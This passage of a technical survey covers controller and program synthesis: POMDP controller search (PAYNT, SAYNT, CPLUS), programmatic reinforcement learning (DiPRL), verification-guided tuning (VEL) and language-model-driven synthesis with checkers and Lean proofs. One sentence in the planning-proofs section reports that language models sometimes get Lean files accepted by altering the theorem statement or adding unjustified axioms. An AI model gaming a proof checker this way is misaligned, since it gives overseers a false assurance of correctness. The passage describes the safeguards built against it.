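Many of these candidates differ only in how their nodes are named. To avoid searching both versions, PAYNT forbids "left" at node 0 and "right" at node 1 in cells 1 and 3, and applies a similar rule to cells 5, 6 and 7. This reduces the family to 5.3 million candidates. The first such restriction is safe, but after several rounds of adding memory, the restrictions can exclude the best controller, as happened on three of the 12 benchmarks.

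### An exact value, but not always the best one

The probability or cost that the model checker computes is exact for the model, apart from rounding, but it doesn't show whether a better controller exists. A complete search through a family proves that no member is better than the best one found, though a controller with more memory might be. By default, the 2022 experiments did not search each family completely. They fixed every hole on which the relaxed policy was consistent, which saves a lot of time but can miss the best candidate. If controllers may be of any size, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some controller reaches the target with more than a given probability.

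Optimality can sometimes be proved anyway, because no controller of any size can do better than the best one that sees the whole state. A controller that matches this bound must therefore be optimal. PAYNT matched it on a grid with 17 states, reaching 0.93 after adding four nodes.

### Comparison with solvers that track beliefs

The main alternative is to track a belief, the probability of being in each state given everything observed so far. A policy that bases its action on the belief alone can be optimal. But there may be infinitely many beliefs, so a solver has to stop exploring them at some point and use an estimate for the rest.

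Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PAYNT with belief-based solvers in Storm and PRISM. Storm was usually the stronger of the two. The table shows the best result from Storm and from PAYNT on six models, with a limit of 30 minutes for PAYNT:

| Model | States | Goal | Storm | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | 17 | high probability | 0.93 (14 s) | 0.93 (under 1 s) |
| Harder version of the grid | 17 | high probability | 0.85 (1,913 s) | 0.92 (874 s) |
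| Drone | 1,226 | high probability | 0.92 (1,902 s) | 0.97 (611 s) |
| Hallway | 61 | few steps | 19.2 (under 1 s) | 14.9 (156 s) |
| Refuelling | 208 | high probability | 0.67 (under 1 s) | 0.67 (170 s) |
| Rock sampling | 6,553 | low cost | 20 (230 s) | 42 (3 s) |

The drone controller needed only two added nodes. PAYNT did badly on rock sampling, where the 1,645 observations give the table very many holes.

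### Combining the two searches

Each method can supply what the other lacks. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, alternate between them in a tool called SAYNT. When Storm stops exploring at some belief, it needs an estimate of what would happen from there. SAYNT uses the value of a controller that PAYNT has already found. If p(s, n) is that controller's probability of success from state s and node n, the estimate for a belief b is

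max over n of Σ b(s) p(s, n)

The robot can achieve this probability by switching to the controller at that point. In the other direction, PAYNT uses Storm's policy to choose which actions to try for each observation. In one small example with about 20 billion candidates, PAYNT alone found the best three-node controller after 105 calls to the model checker, and needed 440 more to prove that no other three-node controller was better. With hints from Storm, it found the same controller after 23 calls.

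The next table lists each result's value, the size of the controller in table entries, and the time taken to find it. Each tool had 15 minutes.

| Model | Goal | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | few steps | 8,223; 42; 118 s | 18,870; 8,100; 376 s | 4,805; 8,100; 173 s |
| Large drone | high probability | 0.90; 6,400; 260 s | 0.68; 280,000; 98 s | 0.96; 140,000; 247 s |
| Large refuelling | high probability | 0.02; 348; 922 s | 0.15; 1,200; 468 s | 0.24; 1,500; 386 s |
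| Hallway | few steps | 15.54; 66; 26 s | 12.55; 1,900; 916 s | 12.55; 1,800; 263 s |
| Rock sampling | low cost | 42; 3,300; under 1 s | 20; 115; 15 s | 20; 115; 235 s |

Lanes+ was designed to be hard for both of the older tools, so the large improvement there is unsurprising. SAYNT's result equals a known lower limit on the number of steps, so it is optimal. For the large refuelling model, the best known upper limit is 0.99, so it is unknown whether 0.24 is close to the best possible value. SAYNT also used a quarter to a third of the memory that Storm needed alone. Its best controllers are often big, but it also returns a smaller one found by PAYNT, which for Lanes+ has 34 entries and takes 6,591 steps.

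### The same search for small decision trees

A decision tree restricts a controller much as partial observation does, since every state that reaches the same leaf must get the same action. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to search for trees when the controller sees the whole state. In its example maze, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels of comparisons. A two-level tree averages 13.3 steps, but converting the best policy into a tree would never produce it.

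Their tool, dtPAYNT, first computes the best policy without restricting it to trees. An SMT solver then checks whether a tree of the chosen shape can represent that policy. If not, the solver identifies a few states, often just two, whose actions conflict, and dtPAYNT splits the family on one of the tree's holes. As before, it discards any group whose bound is no better than the best tree so far.

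The evaluation compared dtPAYNT with the optimizer that Vos and Verwer built for the same problem, on 21 models and trees of up to eight levels. The two tools did about equally well on the ten smaller models, and dtPAYNT was never worse on the 11 larger ones. Its search is complete for a fixed tree shape, but most runs hit the 20-minute limit before finishing, so most of the trees have an exact value but aren't proven optimal. dtPAYNT can also shrink an existing tree piece by piece. For a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 comparisons to 22 in half an hour, losing less than 1% of the best possible performance.

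### Controllers from recurrent networks

For very large models, reinforcement learning may find a good policy when belief exploration and table search both fail. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. Their system, Lexpop, then extracts a simpler policy that imitates the network, as VIPER does with trees. It trains a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values, and fills in the controller's table by running that network on every combination of node and observation. Storm then calculates the controller's exact value.

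Lexpop and SAYNT each had about half an hour per model. On a drone model with 520,000 states, Lexpop's three-node controllers reached the target with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT. The network they were extracted from scored 0.61 in simulation, so the extraction lost little. SAYNT did better on a rock-sampling model with 11,000 states, where its cost was 36.9, compared with 48.7 for Lexpop.

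Lexpop can also search for one controller that works across many versions of a model. PAYNT finds the version on which the current controller performs worst, and Lexpop adds that version to the network's training. This is close to the CEGIS loop, except that the counterexample is a whole model. On a problem with 400 versions and moving obstacles, the average worst-case cost was 87, compared with 2,114 for an earlier gradient-based method. The earlier method was slightly better on the two smallest problems.

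### Learning a controller from a sampler's answers

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, from May 2026, replaces the trained network with a planner that works out each action as it is needed. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, call their method CPLUS. It uses L*, a classic algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about its behaviour. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, had used L* to compress a finished policy. CPLUS adds a check against the specification:

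1. Ask DESPOT, a planner that simulates random futures, which action it would take after various histories of observations.
2. Treat histories as the same node if DESPOT's answers after them have agreed so far. This gives a finite-state controller.
3. Use Storm to calculate the controller's probability of staying safe forever. If it exceeds the threshold, return the controller.
4. Otherwise, collect failing runs until their total probability proves that the controller misses the threshold. Find a point in one of them where the controller and DESPOT disagree, use it to separate histories that step 2 had merged, and go back to step 2. If they never disagree, give up.

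In the paper's example, a robot on a grid four cells wide sees only the colour of its cell and must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. It leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, more than the 0.3 allowed. The second has four nodes, which let it count its moves. It goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells, which succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

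Storm checks each controller before CPLUS returns it, so every returned controller meets the threshold in the model, even if DESPOT's advice was poor. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy stays safe with probability above the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Apart from runs with a total probability of zero, a run can stay safe forever only if it eventually reaches a belief from which safety is certain. The chance of reaching such a belief within d steps rises towards its limit as d grows, so it passes the threshold at some finite d. A controller can therefore remember the first d steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that is certain to stay safe.

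CPLUS may still fail to find such a controller. The proof that it terminates assumes that DESPOT's choices amount to a finite-state controller that exceeds the threshold by some margin, and that DESPOT's discount factor is close enough to 1 to give distant failures almost full weight. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, and the paper does not calculate how much difference this makes.

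In tests with a ten-minute limit, CPLUS had its largest advantage over PAYNT when the controller needed many nodes. One task was to go right 50 times and then down in a hallway whose cells look alike. CPLUS found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, or in 23 seconds with advice from Storm instead of DESPOT, while PAYNT found none. In a card game, the player draws cards at random from a five-card deck with one card missing and has to name the missing card. CPLUS took 45 seconds to find a 118-node controller that met the threshold of 0.5, and PAYNT again found none.

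PAYNT did much better than CPLUS when a controller with one node was enough. On five random 20 × 20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, PAYNT solved four in about a hundredth of a second each, while CPLUS solved none. Storm's belief exploration failed on all the random grids but solved the hallway task in one second and the card game in eight. On every benchmark that CPLUS solved, either PAYNT or Storm also met the threshold. CPLUS's advantage over Storm is mainly that its results are smaller. For a four-card game with one card duplicated, Storm explored 2,526 beliefs, while CPLUS, using Storm's advice, produced a controller with 108 nodes.

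## Learning the structure of the program instead of writing it by hand

A sketch is useful only if it allows a good program, so the person who writes it has to know roughly what shape that program will take. One linear formula is enough to keep a pendulum upright. A robot that must reach several places in a maze needs conditions that send it along different paths, and the designer may not know how many conditions it needs before training starts. If the sketch allows too few, no choice of numbers will work and a loop like that of Zhu and colleagues may run forever, while allowing too many may keep the search from ever finding a good program.

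### Trying one structure at a time

The most direct remedy is to search over structures as well as numbers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does this for job-shop scheduling, where a factory orders the steps of many jobs on its machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Its system, ProRL, generates programs that choose among five standard rules, such as "shortest step first". Each condition in a program compares a weighted sum of five measurements, such as the share of free machines, with zero. ProRL makes random changes to the current program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant by Bayesian optimization, and keeps the best result.

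On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same rules and 3.9% for a conventional solver given an hour per problem. The solver was far better on small problems. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, its schedules were within 0.02% of the best known, while ProRL's were within 9.1%.

ProRL can tune each structure separately because simulating one schedule takes a fraction of a second. Training a walking robot can take millions of simulated steps for a single structure, so repeating that for every structure would be far too slow.

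### A weighted mixture of structures

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, train all the structures at once. Their grammar is

```
E ::= C  |  if B then C else E
B ::= c0 + c1 × x1 + c2 × x2 + … >= 0
```

where x1, x2 and so on are the state variables and C is a simple controller, such as a linear formula. Wherever an E occurs, the grammar offers a choice between stopping with one controller and adding another condition. Qiu and Zhu give each option a weight, with the weights at each choice adding up to 1, and the policy outputs the weighted average of what the options would do.

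An if-statement also makes the output jump when its condition changes from false to true. To remove the jump, they replace "if B then C else E" with

σ(b) × C + (1 − σ(b)) × E

where b is the weighted sum in the condition and σ(b) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The output now changes smoothly with every number in the mixture, so a standard reinforcement learning method can estimate which small changes would raise the reward. The procedure is:

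1. Build the mixture of all structures up to a chosen depth.
2. Hold the weights fixed and improve the numbers in the controllers and conditions.
3. Hold those numbers fixed and improve the weights. Alternate steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops rising.
4. At each choice, keep the option with the largest weight and discard the others.
5. Retrain the numbers in the program that remains.

This method needs no neural oracle. In the main example, a four-legged robot starts at the bottom of a cross-shaped maze and must walk to one of three goals. Each controller blends four skills, which are neural networks already trained to walk up, down, left and right. The search produced a program with three branches, a number nobody had specified. The first branch is 95% "up", the second 95% "left" and the third 87% "right", and the branch conditions depend on the positions of the robot and the goal.

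The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of a run, as a fraction of the starting distance, over ten training runs:

| Task | Learned structure | Program imitating a network | Network using the same skills | Learned structure, no ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross maze | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Random goal | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Running over hurdles | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
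| Pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The learned programs did much better than the imitations, which fits the earlier evidence that the closest imitation may not be the best program. The last column shows how much the learned programs depend on the ready-made skills. Linear controllers were enough on some standard robot tasks. For example, a program for the half-cheetah scored 10,773, compared with 3,569 for an imitation and 14,627 for the network that the imitation copied.

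On three of the four tasks in the table, the structure search and retraining together took fewer simulated steps than training the final structure from scratch. On the cross maze, they took 8 million steps instead of 4 million. The user still has to choose the maximum depth, but limits of 5, 6 and 7 gave similar results.

### What is lost when one structure is kept

Step 4 can change the policy abruptly. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 0.6 to a structure that outputs +1 in some state and 0.4 to one that outputs −1. The mixture outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Step 4 keeps only the first structure, so the program outputs +1, an action the mixture never took in that state during training.

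In the one-dimensional system used earlier, where the next state is s + 0.1(s + a), a push of 0.2 keeps the system at s = −0.2. From that state, a constant push of +1 takes the system past the unsafe limit of 2 in 14 steps. Retraining could repair this example by lowering the constant from +1 to 0.2. But if the discarded structure contained a condition that the task needs, retraining cannot restore it, because step 5 changes only numbers.

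Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, the same three researchers who built ProRL, make the mixture settle on one structure while it is still training. They measure how undecided it is by its entropy

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the structures

where p is a structure's overall weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.056, and the mixture in the example outputs 0.98, so switching to +1 makes almost no difference. DiPRL maximizes

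expected reward − α(H − target)

and adjusts α as it goes, raising it while H is above the target and lowering it once H is below. Early in training the penalty is tiny, so the mixture can explore. A target of zero can force a choice too soon. In DoorKey, a game in which the player must fetch a key and open a door, the average score was 0.61 with a target of zero and 0.95 with a small positive one.

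The paper proves that the total weight of the discarded structures is at most 1 − e⁻ᴴ, and that the change in expected reward is at most this weight times Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and Δ bounds the difference in value between the discarded and retained structures. This guarantee covers expected reward but not safety, and it doesn't account for a second change made at extraction, when hard thresholds replace the smooth function σ.

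### How well DiPRL's programs perform

The tests covered nine tasks, with three training runs per method. The table gives average scores on eight of them, and higher scores are better. The neural network was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and VIPER extracted its trees from that network.

| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | Qiu and Zhu's method, before retraining | Same, after retraining | DiPRL |
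|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −86.6 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 240 | 257 | 260 |
| Running over hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pushing an object | −87.1 | −87.9 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
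| Cross maze | −657 | −997 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

On the ninth task, walking to a random goal, DiPRL's programs ended an average of 0.99 units from the goal, compared with 2.35 for the older method after retraining. DTSemNets, which trains decision trees directly by gradient, scored slightly higher than DiPRL on Acrobot (−79.0) but failed completely on mountain car and DoorKey. VIPER beat DiPRL on Acrobot and mountain car, where it had a good network to copy. Some of DiPRL's leads, such as the one on the lunar lander, are smaller than the variation between runs.

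The drop at extraction was largest on the continuous tasks. On the cross maze, the older method's mixture scored 363 before extraction and −506 after it. The entropy penalty does not explain every such case, since on the hurdles task the older mixture had already settled almost entirely on one structure, yet its score fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds. Qiu and Zhu kept the smooth conditions in their extracted programs, and in their own tests these programs, after retraining, did about as well as the mixtures.

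One of DiPRL's cart-pole programs is short enough to check by eye:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × rotation > 0
then push left
else push right
```

Here "rotation" is the pole's angular velocity. If the pole leans far enough to the right, the sum is negative and the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole. This program gets the full score with a single condition, but DiPRL's cart-pole programs had an average depth of 4.7, out of a maximum of 6. The penalty favours a mixture that has settled on one structure, whatever its size.

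The paper lists two main limitations. Nobody has tested whether people find the programs easier to understand, and the grammar has no loops or ways to refer to time, so DiPRL may settle for a worse program on tasks that need them. The paper also warns that readable code can lead people to trust it more than its behaviour justifies. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses reward to guide its search, and reports better results than leading reinforcement learning methods on driving, walking and object-handling tasks.

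### Sketches copied from weak players

A program's structure can also be learned from examples. In *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*, Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to write sketches for ordinary programming problems. To turn the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 2, 4, 6, for example, the network might write the part of the program that filters the list and leave a hole for the test that picks out even numbers. A conventional search then fills the hole, trying about 3,000 programs per second. They trained the network with randomly chosen time limits for this search, so that it learned to write detailed sketches for familiar problems and vaguer ones for unfamiliar problems.

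That approach needs many problems with known solutions. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, had only two or three recorded matches of a game, too few to train such a network. They wanted programs that could beat a particular strong opponent. Almost every program loses at first, so the win rate gives a search nothing to follow. They therefore searched in two stages:

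1. Look for programs that behave like the recorded player. Test the promising ones against the opponent and keep the one that wins most often.
2. Start a second search from that program, this time judging candidates only by how often they win.

The better search method was simulated annealing, which replaces random parts of a program and sometimes accepts a worse version, though less often as the search goes on. The first program acts as a loose sketch. Any part of it can change, but the useful parts tend to remain.

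One test used Can't Stop, a dice game in which a player can either stop and keep the turn's progress or roll again and risk losing it. The opponent was a strong handwritten strategy tuned by a genetic algorithm. One of the recorded players chose its moves at random and won only 2.8% of its matches against this opponent. Copying it still helped, because it stops about half the time and so makes some of its progress permanent. A program that imitates this needs a way to decide when to stop, such as adding up a score for each temporary marker. The second search can then improve the scoring formula and keep the rest of the program.

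The choice of similarity measure in the first stage made a large difference. Counting matching moves worked poorly because a good player rolls again in most positions, so a program that never stops matches most of the moves. Comparing the final boards worked better. In the paper's example, the recorded player and the program both fill columns of 3 and 5 squares. The player also fills a column of 13 and holds one other square, while the program holds one square elsewhere, so they share 8 of the 23 squares that either occupies, for a score of 0.35. Only annealing with a learned sketch produced programs that won more than half their matches.

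The second game was MicroRTS, in which players gather resources, train units and fight. The opponent was COAC, the handwritten program that had won the 2020 competition. Two of the recorded players had never beaten COAC on any of the four maps, but annealing with sketches learned from one of them still reached win rates close to 100%. Without learned sketches, neither search method beat COAC on the larger maps within two days. Each win rate comes from two matches, one from each starting position, against the same opponent that guided the search, so it doesn't measure how the program would do against other opponents.

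### Letting the verifier adjust the numbers

None of these searches includes a proof about how the finished program behaves. *Scheduling That Speaks* gives an example of verifying a policy, but only after the search. DiPRL's cart-pole program has a form that solvers handle well, so someone with an environment model could try to verify it, as Bastani and colleagues did with their trees. Qiu and Zhu's maze program would be much harder to verify because it calls four neural networks.

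Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, add the missing proof. Their system, VEL, works as follows:

1. Learn a program with Qiu and Zhu's method, using linear controllers. Its structure stays fixed from here on.
2. Use Flow*, a tool for analysing continuous systems, to compute a series of sets that together contain every state the system can reach, including the states between control steps.
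3. Measure how far these sets violate the specification. If the violation is zero, the program is proved correct.
4. Otherwise, test a small random change to the numbers in both directions, as Zhu and colleagues do when fitting a linear sketch, but move towards the smaller violation. Go back to step 2.

For a requirement such as x ≤ 0.05, the violation is the largest amount by which x exceeds 0.05 in any state in the set. VEL takes the larger violation when two requirements must both hold and the smaller when either one is enough. The violation for a whole run is the largest violation at any time, including the amount by which the final set extends outside the target.

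In the one-dimensional system, the controller a = −ks multiplies s by 1.1 − 0.1k at each step. Suppose the system starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and must be within 0.1 of zero after five steps. With k = 3, the final set extends to 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.164, so the violation is 0.064. The verifier computes a violation of 0.054 for k = 3.1 and 0.074 for k = 2.9, so VEL increases k. At k = 4, the final set extends only to 0.084, so the violation is zero, which proves that the controller meets the requirement from every starting state.

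The sets are exact in this example, but for nonlinear systems they are usually too large, like VESPA's boxes, and the excess grows with each step. A program may therefore fail the check without having a failing run to learn from. VEL instead adjusts the program until the verifier's overestimate meets the specification, so in effect it looks for a program that is both correct and easy to prove correct.

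### What VEL proved

Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 specifications, including cruise control, a quadrotor, cart-pole and a pendulum, and it found a verified program for each. Seven programs passed verification the first time. The other seven had done well in simulation but failed verification, and the loop fixed them in 2 to 196 seconds.

For comparison, Wang and Zhu trained neural networks for the same tasks and tried to verify them with ReachNN* and Verisig. Neither tool produced a proof for four of the 14 specifications. Where the tools succeeded, they usually took longer than VEL needed to verify its final program. The main exception was mountain car, which took Verisig 52 seconds and VEL 233. These results are evidence that programs are practical to verify inside a loop, but they don't rank the verifiers, because both the controllers and the tools differ.

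Most of the proofs cover a limited time. For the pendulum, an oscillator and a cart on a spring, Wang and Zhu proved safety for unlimited time with the same kind of argument as the Pong proof, showing that every run from the starting region returns to it safely. The starting regions are small. The pendulum starts within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of upright, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 20° in their version. The oscillator starts in a square only 0.02 wide.

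The proof also applies to the smooth version of each if-statement. The oscillator's program, before the loop adjusted it, was

```
if 28.33 × x1 + 4.23 × x2 + 4.16 >= 0
then 6.79 × x1 − 8.56 × x2 + 0.35
else 11.01 × x1 − 13.50 × x2 + 8.71
```

At x1 = −0.15 and x2 = 0.1, the condition is true, so an ordinary if-statement would output −1.52. The controller that the verifier analyses instead weights the two branches. The weighted sum is 0.33, which gives the first branch a weight of 0.58 and the second 0.42, so the output is +1.49, a push in the opposite direction. An engineer who copied the printed program into ordinary code would be running a different controller, which the proof would not cover.

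VEL can also stop making progress while the violation is still above zero. This may mean that the verifier is too imprecise, or that no choice of numbers makes the structure safe. The loop of Zhu and colleagues adds a branch when one formula is not enough, but VEL's loop cannot, so the user would have to learn a new structure.

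## Language models as the source of candidate programs

Most of the synthesizers described so far search a set of programs that a person defined in advance, using holes, a grammar or a maximum depth. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can instead write a candidate in an ordinary programming language such as Python. Nobody has to write a grammar, and the program can use any feature of the language, such as loops and lists. The rest of the CEGIS loop can stay the same. A checker tests the candidate, and any counterexample goes into the next request to the language model.

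This change has two drawbacks. Sketch's solver never repeats a refuted candidate, and it can prove that a sketch has no solution. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution. Adding a counterexample to the request makes some answers less likely but excludes none of them, so the model may propose the same wrong program again. Even a hundred failed attempts do not prove that no correct program exists.

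A language model can propose the same program many times. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) sent the same request to the open model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B until an answer passed the checker or time ran out. On 42 tasks involving recursive functions, only 165 of its 1,159 answers were distinct. On one task, 516 attempts produced just two different programs. The experiment is an extreme case because its requests contained no feedback. But in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) found that models may give answers that contradict counterexamples listed in the request. Testing each candidate on the known counterexamples first, as enumerative search does, catches such answers, but the model still has to produce a better one.

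### Checking a property instead of giving a score

Many systems, including FunSearch, which found the maze program mentioned earlier, give the language model only its program's score as feedback. A score does not show where a program went wrong, so these systems rely on generating many candidates to find good ones. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) replaces the score with a property that a checker can test, and provides a counterexample when the test fails.

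A planning task has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with rules about when it is allowed and what it changes. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. A heuristic is a function h that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Hill climbing is a simple search method that repeatedly moves to a next state with a lower h. It never backtracks, so it fails if it reaches a state where no move lowers h.

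Pereira and colleagues ask for a heuristic that rules this out, which they call direct. From the starting state, consider every state that hill climbing could reach through moves that each lower h. Each of these states must either be a goal or have another move that lowers h, and none of them may be a dead end. The value then falls at every step, so no state can repeat. Since there are finitely many states, hill climbing must reach the goal. Their loop is:

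1. Give the language model the rules of the domain, two training tasks and some example heuristics from other domains, and ask for a heuristic in Python.
2. On each training task, follow the series of moves that lower h. Stop at the first state that has no such move.
3. If there is such a state, send the language model the task, the state, its value and the values of all its next states. Include the definition of the property and all earlier attempts with their failures. Check the new heuristic as in step 2.
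4. If no training task gives a counterexample, return the heuristic.

In one Blocksworld task, block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the arm was holding a block, and added two if the held block's destination was not ready. The starting state scored 2 × 2 = 4. Picking up block 3 gave 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, because block 1 still occupied its destination, and picking up block 1 also gave 5. Both possible moves raised the value, so hill climbing was stuck at the start.

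The final heuristic detects that the two blocks are in each other's way and adds the two extra actions to the score from the beginning. The starting state now scores 6, which is the number of actions the task needs, since one block has to go on the table temporarily. Picking up either block lowers the score to 5.

### Results and the limits of checking training tasks

The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten planning domains, with 90 test tasks in each. Most were much larger than the training tasks. The table shows how many of the 900 test tasks each heuristic solved with a limit of five minutes per task. Best-first search stores the states it has found and always continues from the one with the lowest value, so it can go back when it gets stuck.

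| Source of the heuristic | Hill climbing | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Property and counterexamples | 623 | – |
| Same loop, told only which task it failed and how long it searched | 412 | 573 |
| Best of 25 independent attempts | 430 | 573 |
| FF, a standard handwritten heuristic | 30 | 298 |

The loop needed an average of 3.4 candidates per domain instead of 25. Checking them took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 processor-hours for the earlier method, because the checker stops at the first failure. However, another method did better on four of the ten domains. In Blocksworld, the best of 25 attempts solved all 90 tasks by hill climbing, while the direct heuristics solved 77.

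The full method and the score-only version differed in their stated goals as well as their feedback. The full method's prompt included a failing state and an instruction to make hill climbing work, while the score-only prompt called for a heuristic that solves more tasks with best-first search. Some of the difference in results under hill climbing may therefore come from the stated goal rather than the counterexamples.

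If the check finishes on a training task, it proves that hill climbing solves that task. Some tasks have too many improving paths to follow, so each check was limited to 30 seconds, and a task counted as passed if the time ran out. The check proves nothing about tasks outside the training set.

The evidence for those tasks is good but incomplete. Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 runs (three on each of the 900 test tasks), but about 830 runs ran out of time, and some of these might have got stuck later. Each run also follows a single path, whereas the property covers every improving path. A bad heuristic can at worst leave the planner without a plan. It cannot produce an invalid one, because the planner only takes actions that the rules allow.

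### From training tasks to every task

A proof can cover a whole domain if someone defines which tasks belong to it. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, used GPT-5.6-Sol to write both a planning program and a proof that it always works. The program takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. The theorem is

for all s and g: if (s, g) is a valid task, the returned plan can be carried out from s and reaches g

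Both the program and the proof are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A small trusted part of Lean checks every step of the proof, so it does not matter that a language model wrote it.

Stein and colleagues obtained complete proofs for 12 of 13 domains. For seven, the language model wrote the whole proof at once and corrected it after error messages. For the other five, it applied sketching to the proof, writing an outline that could leave some intermediate claims unproved and then proving those one by one. The full process took between 9 and 54 minutes per domain. In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every test task the researchers tried, but the language model could not prove that the program would always succeed.

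Language models sometimes get a Lean file accepted without proving the intended theorem, for instance by changing the statement or adding an unjustified axiom. The system therefore compares the final theorem with the original, rejects code that redefines notation, checks the axioms and rebuilds the file from scratch.

The proof still depends on a person's definition of a valid task. In the Spanner domain, a man collects spanners along a one-way path and uses each one to tighten a single nut. The definition must require at least as many spanners as nuts, or no program could satisfy the theorem. The experiment also started from strategies that an earlier study had found, so it tests proof writing more than strategy discovery. *LeanPlan* (2026) pairs model-written heuristics with proofs of a different property, admissibility, which means the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost.

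### A sketch written by a language model

A controller's numbers matter as much as its structure. Language models can write a plausible control rule but are poor at choosing its coefficients, so a good structure may score badly and be discarded. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera et al., 2025) leaves the coefficients to a numerical optimizer. The language model writes a complete program, and the system replaces every number with a blank parameter. The optimizer then fills in the blanks by making random changes, running the controller in a simulator and keeping the changes that raise the reward.

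The program with blanks is a sketch, and its parameters are holes. Unlike in the racing search, a language model writes the sketch and can write a new one in each round. DiPRL also learns a structure, but only from a grammar that a person supplied.

In each request, the system gives the language model two of the best programs so far and prompts it for a better one. It treats programs that differ only in their numbers as the same program and stores their structure once. The language model was Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. The table compares the full method with the same search run without the optimizer for the same amount of time. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

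| Task | Without optimizer | With optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backwards | 34 | 153 |

The gains were largest for the robots with the most joints. For those three robots, the reward is proportional to speed, and the controllers reached 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5 metres per second. The pendulum program is short:

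```
if |angle| > π / 6.512 then push = sign(velocity)
else push = 9.437 × sin(angle) − 2.746 × velocity
```

The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. When the pendulum is more than about 28° from upright, the program pushes in the direction it is already swinging, which builds up speed. Near the top, it switches to a balancing rule. (The program reverses the sign of the angle, so the positive first term does push the pendulum back towards upright.)

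All five programs have fewer than 35 lines, but some are less clear than they look. Two conditions in the ball-in-cup program test whether an absolute value is greater than a negative number. Both are always true, so the program is equivalent to a fixed linear formula. The half-cheetah program names its fourth, fifth and sixth readings "vel", although its header describes the first eight as positions. A reader who trusted the names would misunderstand the controller. The researchers tested the programs only in simulation and proved nothing about their safety.

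*Code to Control* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for continuous tasks. A language model writes the features that the controller computes from its observations, and an optimizer fits their weights to the reward.

### Comparison with dedicated solvers

Egolf and colleagues tested how well language models do without a loop that feeds back errors. They used four kinds of problem:

- reactive synthesis, which builds a circuit or similar machine that must respond correctly to an endless stream of inputs
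- syntax-guided synthesis, in the format of Alur and colleagues
- distributed protocols with holes, where several computers exchange messages
- recursive functions with holes, such as functions on lists and trees

A solver designed for each problem competed with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-5. Qwen could keep trying until the time limit of 10 or 15 minutes, while GPT-5 had one attempt at a medium reasoning setting. The table gives the number of problems solved:

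| Problem | Total | Dedicated solver | Qwen | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
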